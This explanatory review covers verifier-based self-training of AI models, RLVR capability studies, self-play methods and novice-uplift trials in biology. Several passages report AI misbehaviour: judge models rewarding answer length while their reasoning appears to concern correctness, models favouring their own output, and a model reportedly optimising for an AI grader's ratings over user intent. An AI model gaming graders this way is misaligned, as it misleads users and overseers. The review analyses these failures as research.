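*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, a system modelled on AlphaZero. The paper reports that a version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and reinforcement learning made successful steps more likely, so the people who supplied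 the original problems didn't have to supply proofs.

Mistakes in translation did less harm than they would in most synthetic data, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement. Any proof of it that Lean accepts is correct, so the system can learn from it. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

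The Olympiad problems that AlphaProof attempted already had solutions, but in 2026 AI models began to settle major questions that nobody had answered. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the proof's main ideas came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the proof's standard.

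Many more results followed, often with versions that Lean had checked:

- In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and the first construction of a "non-sofic" group, a central open question in the study of symmetry. Another result concerned games played with quantum information. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school on that problem.
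- In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the release included a Lean version.
- In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, again with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many problems, even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is out of reach for efficient algorithms.

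These results refute the most popular form of the ceiling claim, that a model can only repackage what people have already written. They are compatible with the data-processing inequality, because a theorem follows from axioms the model already had.

Lean leaves some checking to people. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and decide whether the result matters. Lean also can't check whether a result is new, so it would not have exposed the error when an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that the maintainer of the problem list did not know about.

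The results are much weaker evidence about training on self-generated data. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for a model that has helped solve open problems in mathematics, gives general credit to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so self-generated data must have contributed something. But the post does not separate the effect of that data from the effects of human text or a larger model.

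Success also depends partly on the effort spent on each problem after training. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a group of AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes solution using an unreleased model. A model that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the one that passes a check can find a new proof even if it has never trained on its own output. AlphaProof is therefore better evidence than the Navier–Stokes solution that training on checked proofs helps, though its results were less spectacular.

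An exact measure of success does not guarantee progress either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a machine-learning technique as effective as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The models could test any idea by running it, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Although the experiment covers just one technique, it shows that a verifier is of little use if the generator never produces a good idea, or if each check costs so much that the generator can try only a few.

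AI agents did much better on a different kind of research problem, where results could be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, in small open-weight models. The agents could train a model for about half an hour, measure its behaviour with public tests and try again. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

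### Where checking is a judgment

Outside mathematics and programming, developers often have to rely on judgments of an answer's quality, and increasingly a model makes those judgments. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that inferred a user's requirements from a conversation, then decided whether a reply met them. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier judgments, with no correct answers for comparison. Although the replies were the same each round, it accepted fewer of them every time until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms still looked plausible, so someone reading a few might not have noticed the problem.

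Another of their judges learned to judge solutions by their length, even though its training data was correctly labelled. The team was training it to recognise correct solutions in mathematics, programming and logic. By accident, all the correct examples came from one family of models, which wrote long answers, and all the incorrect ones came from another, which wrote short answers. The judge's training score kept rising, while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving. Its written reasoning still appeared to be about correctness. The team solved the problem by mixing the sources so that length no longer predicted correctness.

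Inconsistency alone did less damage. Li and colleagues had a third judge apply a list of requirements to the same 1,000 replies 16 times, and it gave identical verdicts all 16 times on only 24% of them. Training with this judge still worked well, presumably because its random errors mostly cancelled out. They describe much of this as ongoing work and give few figures, so these cases illustrate how judges can fail but not how often they do.

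Li and colleagues recommend keeping the judge fixed while the other model trains. That prevents drift, but by Yi and colleagues' theorem, the model also gradually adopts the judge's biases. Developers can correct a judge with new labels from people, if those people can tell good answers from bad ones.

Research proposals are a hard test of judgment, because nobody knows in advance which will work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and score the proposals again. The team kept 92 pairs for which the researchers were confident of their preference, and estimates that another experienced researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

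With only 92 pairs, guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. AI models were settling famous mathematical problems in the same year, so great skill at problems whose answers can be checked does not seem to guarantee good research judgment.

The test may understate what models can do. A reader's comment on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that the model wrote very little and could not search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and researchers could be wrong about which project would succeed. But that makes matters worse for training, because a model that learned to match these preferences perfectly would still have learned only what experienced researchers tend to like.

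Epoch AI has tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff grade the results by the standards they apply to one another (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard for an employee on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

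That preference is a serious flaw in a verifier. If a developer asks such a model to choose training examples from human and machine-written reports, it will tend to discard the better human ones, and the next model will learn from worse examples. A more capable verifier may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so.

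Using a different model as the judge avoids direct self-preference, but the student can still learn to please the judge instead of the user. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one user's impression and does not establish how OpenAI trained the model, but Yi and colleagues' theory would predict such behavior in a model trained on another model's verdicts.

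## Does self-training create new abilities or bring out old ones?

How far self-training can improve a model depends on whether it only brings out abilities the model already has (elicitation) or also adds new ones (acquisition). Gains from elicitation stop once the model uses those abilities every time they are needed, while acquisition could let the model solve problems after each round that it couldn't solve before.

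Most of the evidence on whether self-training creates new abilities comes from studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for answers that can be checked automatically. Researchers usually give the model from before training (the base model) hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

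### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for elicitation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained with RLVR to their base models in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, in one comparison by nearly 30%. But with tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

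The base models also already assigned a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Distillation from a stronger teacher did extend the range of problems a model could solve, so the models were capable of gaining abilities that RLVR did not give them.

A model can improve on a test and yet solve fewer of its problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first with probability 0.05 per attempt and the second with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.5 and lowers the second to 0. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

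| Attempts per problem | Base, first problem | Base, second problem | Base, average | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The trained model is seven times better on a single attempt, but it can never solve more than half the test, and the base model overtakes it at 21 attempts. Even if the trained model kept a 0.01 probability of solving the second problem, its pass@64 would be 0.74, below the base model's 0.84.

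*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar two-problem curves to explain the results of Yue and colleagues. RLVR maximises the average reward, so it can make a model worse at a few problems if that makes it better at many others. For example, a model might learn to start every geometry problem with coordinates, which solves most of them quickly, but stop trying the trick that a few of them need.

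### Counting gains and losses

A crossover in the averages shows only that the problems a trained model can no longer solve outnumber those it can newly solve, and there may still be some of the latter. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared eight trained models with their base models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, using up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. They counted a question as solvable by a model if at least one attempt was correct.

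All eight models lost more questions than they gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, for example, gained 48 and lost 175, out of about 3,400. Both it and its base model solved another 2,388. The differences were much smaller for the two models with 14 billion parameters, which gained 8 and 16 questions and lost 23 each, out of 2,950. Chance could explain some of these gains and losses, because a model that solves a question about once in several thousand attempts will succeed in some runs and fail in others.

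Most of the benefit of training was on questions that both ProRL and its base model could solve. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, in which neighbouring points need different colours, ProRL was right 96% of the time on its first attempt and the base model 12%. After 2,048 attempts at each puzzle, both had solved them all. On questions about counting animals' legs, ProRL was right 28% of the time on its first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% of the questions and the base model 40%.

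A model can train on a narrow subject without losing coverage. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics dataset in two ways, by fine-tuning it on worked solutions and by RLVR. The fine-tuned model's coverage stayed level or grew on all six tests, while the RLVR model's shrank on four. On Minerva, the RLVR model scored higher than the fine-tuned model with one attempt (41% to 36%) but lower with 256 (55% to 67%).

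### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, because an attempt counts as correct if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is nonsense. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

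In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also requires sound reasoning in the chain of thought (CoT) a model writes before its answer. They compared a model with 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR. The base model caught up as usual under ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it had none on Minerva.

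They also explain how a reward for the final answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning and $\beta$ the chance after flawed reasoning. RLVR compares each attempt with the batch average. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large batch, attempts with sound reasoning differ from the average by

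$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, so sound reasoning becomes more common on average. But an attempt that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning still gets the full reward, so training reinforces its mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly, but many of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

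Lucky answers probably explain only part of the crossover. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school-level questions and 5 of 6 AIME questions, slightly more than the trained model, but this is a very small sample. Wen and colleagues covered many more questions, but they used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, and it may have marked down the base model's solutions for their untidy style. They ran the judge several times per solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The best evidence against luck as the full explanation is that Yue and colleagues also found base models overtaking trained ones in programming, where a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

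### Longer training

Most of the trained models in these studies had only a short period of RLVR on one kind of task. ProRL (short for "prolonged reinforcement learning"), a 2025 study, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of steps on a wide variety of tasks, with measures to stop it from settling on a narrow range of answers too early. The study reported that the trained model outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given, and that it solved some problems the base model never solved.

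The tests by Wu and colleagues in *The Invisible Leash?* support a weaker version of this claim. At the largest number of attempts they tried, ProRL kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle, including a harder form of graph colouring, but not on most tasks. Four of ProRL's developers co-wrote the paper, so the less favourable result does not come from a rival group.

On two mathematics tests, a model's coverage first rose during RLVR, then fell below its starting level. A developer who looked only at the final version would have concluded that the training never increased coverage.

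### Putting known skills together

A model may be able to carry out every step of a solution and still almost never complete it. If a problem has five steps, and the model gets each right 30% of the time independently of the others, it completes all five with probability $0.3^5\approx0.0024$. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5\approx0.17$, about 70 times higher.

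Wang and colleagues tested this with invented rules of calculation, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one system, numbers appeared as coded steps forwards and backwards along a line. The researchers used RLVR to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Before training, the models failed to solve many of these chains in any of 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those chains at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%.

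Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 will usually fail 128 times in a row, but it has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, some of these chains were probably within the base models' reach. But a user who can make only a few attempts would see the model go from useless to useful. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

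RLVR can also directly teach models to combine skills. In an earlier experiment that several of these papers cite, Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld combinations such as $f(g(x))$. The models then learned to combine the functions through RLVR, and the skill carried over to new settings.

Reward for the final answer does not always lead to the right combination. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed an idealised model that already has all the necessary skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. They prove that what happens to a skill at a given step depends on the ratio

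$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{model uses the skill at this step})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{model does not})}$$

Training makes the choice more common if $\rho$ is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. Suppose the correct first step leads to a right answer only 10% of the time, because the model usually gets the second step wrong, while a crude shortcut leads to a right answer 20% of the time. Then $\rho = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5$, and training makes the model less likely to take the correct first step. If the model could complete the second step 60% of the time, $\rho$ would be 3 and training would reinforce the correct method. Training on the same task with the same reward can therefore help or harm, depending on how capable the base model already is.

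The number of training rounds needed grows with the square of the solution's length when every correct step has a clear advantage, but it can grow exponentially without that advantage. A combination lock is an extreme example of the second case, because getting nine of ten digits right is no better than getting none right.

### A little help from a teacher

A model learns nothing from a problem through RLVR when all its attempts fail, so it cannot learn from problems just beyond its reach, which would extend its abilities most. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with a small amount of outside help. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those barely within its reach or just outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on teacher-written solutions to 20 of these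 problems before applying RLVR. They repeated the procedure three times, retesting the model at the start of each round to find its new limits.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had left unsolved after 256 attempts. They left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have lost 38 that the base models had solved. Wu and colleagues found roughly the reverse, with more problems lost than gained.

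But the base models' scores look suspiciously low. One of the five is the model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge solutions to AIME problems. In this study, it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 17% in 256 attempts. If the test cut off long answers or rejected their format, some of the gain may have come from learning to write answers of the right length and format. The training also used the teacher's solutions, so it was not pure self-training. But a few dozen examples cannot contain much of the knowledge needed for hundreds of problems, so the result suggests that a small outside contribution can produce a large improvement.

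### Self-training with no teacher

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) removed the teacher altogether. The experiment used a version of Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. Each task gave the model two examples of a change to a piece of text, such as turning a full name into initials. The model had to write a short program that made the same change and also worked on hidden examples. An exact checker ran the program and compared the results.

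Strozzi created the tasks by generating random programs and running them, so nobody had to write solutions. The model never trained on those programs, only on programs it had written itself that passed the check. Two rounds of this helped, but the second helped less. Averaged over four separate training runs, pass@8 on easier tasks rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On harder tasks it rose by 5.1 points and then 2.8. If each improvement made the next one easier, one would expect the second round's gains to be larger.

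The starting model was still ahead when both had more attempts. The figures below are from one of the four runs.

| Model | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

At 64 attempts, the starting model scored higher than the trained model in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. On the easier tasks, going from 8 to 64 attempts added 22 points to the starting model's score but only 8.5 to the trained model's. The trained model concentrated on fewer approaches per task, so its extra attempts were more often repeats. This happened even though the set of correct programs it trained on had become more varied, which shows that diverse training data does not guarantee diverse output.

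Strozzi also warns that a score of zero does not always mean a model lacks an ability. Some categories of task appeared to be beyond the starting model, and self-training seemed to unlock a few of them. But those categories had at most five tasks each, and the starting model solved similar tasks in larger samples.

This is good evidence that self-training with a perfect checker can stay within the limits of the starting model, but not that it always does. The experiment covered one small model, one kind of task and two rounds. It also used generate-check-retrain, which trains the model only on its successes and does nothing to push it towards unusual approaches. Strozzi acknowledges that prolonged reinforcement learning could give different results.

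### Three starting points

These results fit together better if the effect of training depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes three cases:

- The model sometimes produces complete solutions. RLVR then makes them more common, and most of the improvement is in pass@1.
- The model can do each part but rarely or never puts the parts together. RLVR can teach the combination if the model occasionally stumbles on it. Otherwise the model needs examples, hints or rewards for partial success.
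- The model lacks one or more of the parts. RLVR has little to work with, and the model usually needs new training data first.

Most of Yue and colleagues' results, and Strozzi's, belong to the first case, and the experiments on combining functions belong to the second. Cai and colleagues chose problems near the limit of what a model could solve, where a few worked solutions could supply the missing part or show how to combine the known parts.

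Qu tested the idea on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 37142 gives 71423 and then 01423. Qu first fine-tuned the models on single operations, then in some cases on 100 or 300 examples of combinations, and finally applied the same RLVR to all of them. Qwen3-1.7B had the following results on new combinations of two to four operations.

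| Training before RLVR | pass@1 before RLVR | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% | 17% | 3% | 38% |
| F and G | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% | 45% | 18% | 48% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

The model that had learned both operations performed each one perfectly but never solved a combination, and RLVR did not help. After training on 100 examples of combinations, it occasionally succeeded, and RLVR then improved it greatly. Its pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%, so RLVR increased the share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts as well as its reliability. With 300 examples, the model could already solve most of the test before RLVR, which left little to improve except reliability.

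One of the three models, Gemma-3-1B, seemed to be an exception. Like the others, it had solved no test combinations before RLVR, but afterwards it solved 48% on a single attempt. The training records showed that Gemma had been able to solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were enough for learning to begin. A model that fails every test problem may therefore still be able to gain the ability through training.

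Qu's models solved none of the combinations, probably because they had only practised one operation at a time and had not learned to continue to the next. The calculation with five steps leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that a model that gets each step right will solve the whole problem. Wang and colleagues used larger models, most of which had already learned to follow instructions and work through a problem in stages, so getting better at individual steps was enough.

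The three cases are easier to tell apart in an experiment than in real work, because there is no agreed list of the skills needed to prove a theorem or diagnose a disease. Qu also notes that the experiment does not show whether measuring the parts separately adds anything to measuring how often the model produces a complete solution. In one condition, models failed almost every test of G on its own but could use it within a combination.

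Nearly all this evidence comes from small models. Leading commercial models are much larger and are trained for longer on more varied tasks. They have probably learned more of the parts, which would put more problems into the first two cases. But outsiders usually cannot obtain the base versions, so they cannot check how much RLVR added. The open mathematical problems that AI models solved in 2026 do not settle the question either, since a base model with a proof checker and enough attempts might also have solved some of them.

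### Models that set their own tasks

In the experiments so far, people or programs supplied the problems. Some researchers have tried to remove that limit as well, by having models write their own. R-Zero, introduced in 2025, trains two models together. A questioner writes mathematics problems and a solver answers each one several times. No answer key exists, so the system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the questioner's reward is

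$$r=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for writing near-duplicates. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree, on the theory that the problem is then hard but solvable. The solver trains on the problems in this range and learns to give the majority answer more often.

Training a solver on its own majority answers resembles AlphaZero's games against itself, except that nothing outside the models determines which answers are correct. The solver is supposed to learn most from problems on which only half its attempts agree, but the majority answer is least reliable on those problems and may well be wrong. If the solver makes the same mistake consistently, training reinforces it.

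In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied chains of operations) ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds, including R-Zero and Absolute Zero, another well-known method that uses no outside examples. With all six, accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined. R-Zero peaked in round 4, when the solver answered 43% of new problems correctly on a single attempt. By round 15, that had fallen to 29%. Its pass@8 fell from 75% to 56%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell by almost half.

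Several things could cause this, including wrong answers in the training data and the disappearance of the generation-verification gap. Wang and colleagues argue that the two models eventually stop producing anything new for the solver to learn. To measure this, they train a small model on the data from one round and see how well it predicts the data from the next. If the new data is harder to predict, it contains patterns that the previous round did not. They call the difference learnable information gain:

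$$C_t=\big(\text{prediction error on round } t\big)-\big(\text{prediction error on round } t-1\big)$$

If the small model captures the previous round's distribution $P_{t-1}$ perfectly, this equals

$$C_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1})$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two rounds differ and is never negative. $H$, the entropy, measures how varied each round's data is. The gain is therefore large if the new round differs from the last one and is at least as varied.

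In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, it fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping the runs shortly after the warning raised the average final accuracy from 39% to 46%, less than a point below the average from choosing each run's best round in hindsight. Adding selected outside problems allowed further progress, raising the average score of the team's own method on seven mathematics tests from 53.6% to 55.7%.

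The measure is useful for deciding when to stop, but it measures less than its name suggests. A round of random digits would score well because it is hard to predict, though a model could learn nothing from it. A score of zero does not prove that two rounds are the same, because if the new data is different but less varied, the two effects can cancel out. The measure also does not account for whether the answers are right, so a model that was learning new mistakes would appear to be making progress.

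### Starting from nothing

R-Zero and similar methods start with a model already trained on a vast amount of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two models with random parameters. One, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. A computer runs the programs, and the other model, the learner, trains to predict their output one byte at a time.

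The main difficulty was how to reward the generator. The researchers first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but the generator could then succeed by producing random bytes. They instead rewarded programs whose output pushes the learner's parameters further in the direction they have recently been moving. Patterns the learner has already mastered hardly move its parameters, and noise moves them in no consistent direction, so the highest rewards go to programs that build on what the learner has recently learned.

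The learner never trained on any natural data, yet its predictions of English text, images, music and speech improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power. The improvement followed the same kind of formula that describes ordinary pretraining,

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $C$ the amount of computing and $E$ a level below which the error is not expected to fall. Training on randomly chosen programs in the same language helped far more slowly, so most of the benefit came from the generator's choice of what to teach. The learner could also pick up new tasks from examples in its input. The researchers did use two kinds of natural data, web text and DNA, to choose settings such as the learning rate, but this gave the learner very little information about either.

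The learner seems to have acquired general methods of prediction that it did not have at the start, such as detecting that a sequence repeats or that one pattern sits inside another. These new abilities are useful for almost any data and, like AlphaZero's knowledge of chess, follow from computation alone. But a steady fall in prediction error does not mean that the learner can write English or answer questions. It can use the beginning of a document to predict the rest, but it has no information about what a word means or which city is the capital of France.

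## What does a person without expertise lack when the subject is hazardous?

A model can learn general methods of prediction from computer programs alone, but hazardous help requires particular facts and instructions that work in the real world. The argument that someone with no scientific training cannot teach an open-weight model to give such help has three premises:

1. Teaching a model something new requires a source that contains it.
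2. It also requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.
3. A person without expertise, experiments or trusted advisers has neither.

If all three are true, the person cannot add to the model's dangerous knowledge. They also won't notice the mistakes that their training reinforces.

### The source and the check

The first premise holds for facts that left no trace in the model or its training data. It is too strong for consequences of what the model already contains, since AlphaZero worked out excellent chess from the rules. But AlphaZero could score every game exactly, and researchers in the natural sciences can rarely score an answer that way. A program can often check a candidate solution in mathematics immediately and at almost no cost, whereas *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only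 partly informative. A model might therefore deduce something true about biology from what it has read, but nobody could be sure without an experiment.

The second premise also needs a qualification, because training can tolerate random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. A person mainly needs a way to catch the mistakes a model makes consistently, and those are also the hardest for a novice to see. For example, someone who can't read Hungarian would approve a model's correct and incorrect translations into Hungarian at the same rate, so the translations they kept for training would be no more accurate than the ones they rejected.

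In practical projects, people can also learn little about the individual steps from the final result. Suppose someone restores an old piano by following a model's ten instructions, each of which has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are right is $0.8^{10}\approx0.11$. If the piano sounds terrible, the owner learns that at least one instruction was wrong, but not which. On average, the outcome provides about half a bit of information, while finding out which instructions were right would take about seven bits. An experienced restorer gets much more information because they can tell at each stage whether the work is going well.

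### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers have tested part of the third premise, which is a claim about people. The largest hands-on study is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research group Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 participants who had minimal laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a complex biological workflow. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

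Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps, but none of the differences in success rates was statistically significant in the main analysis. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6 times, so they could not rule out that AI slightly reduced success or that it doubled it.

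The models were good at general step-by-step guidance but often got specifics wrong. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask the right follow-up question. Heavier use of the models did not predict success on the one task with enough data to check. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

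The result surprised many experts. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, recalls in a post for the research organisation METR (2026) that an OpenAI model had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

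*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks on one of the core tasks, carried out for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It changes the explanation for the result more than the result itself. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong ones, and 31 of the 60 made their last attempt with a selection of materials or a method that could not have worked. Only 12 people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 whose approach was sound.

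Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, held the novices back. The 41% may overstate the whole group's hands-on skill, since people who chose the right approach may also have been more careful at the bench. But choosing the approach required no manual skill. Novices depended on the model being right, and about half of those who got that far went ahead with a plan that was bound to fail. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

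### Novices at a computer

A study of computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with AI did better than the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

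The models often did even better alone than novices did with their help. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with access to several models scored 25%. Most participants (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Participants' own judgment apparently made the answers worse. They were also poor at judging whether they were right. When participants with AI said they were completely certain, their average score was about 45%, compared with about 35% for participants without it.

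People did help in one exception, *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions. Novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is useful for more open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions online, so this result is less reliable than the others.

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so newer models cannot explain why AI helped so much more in this study than in the laboratory. Few people finished the laboratory work, but this explains only part of the gap, because even the top of that trial's plausible range is well below a fourfold improvement. The tasks were also very different. A test question written by an expert already contains the relevant details in the right technical terms, and the participant only has to return an answer, which the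 model can write. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice what matters, describe it to the model, judge the reply and act on it, and a mistake at any of these stages can ruin the work.

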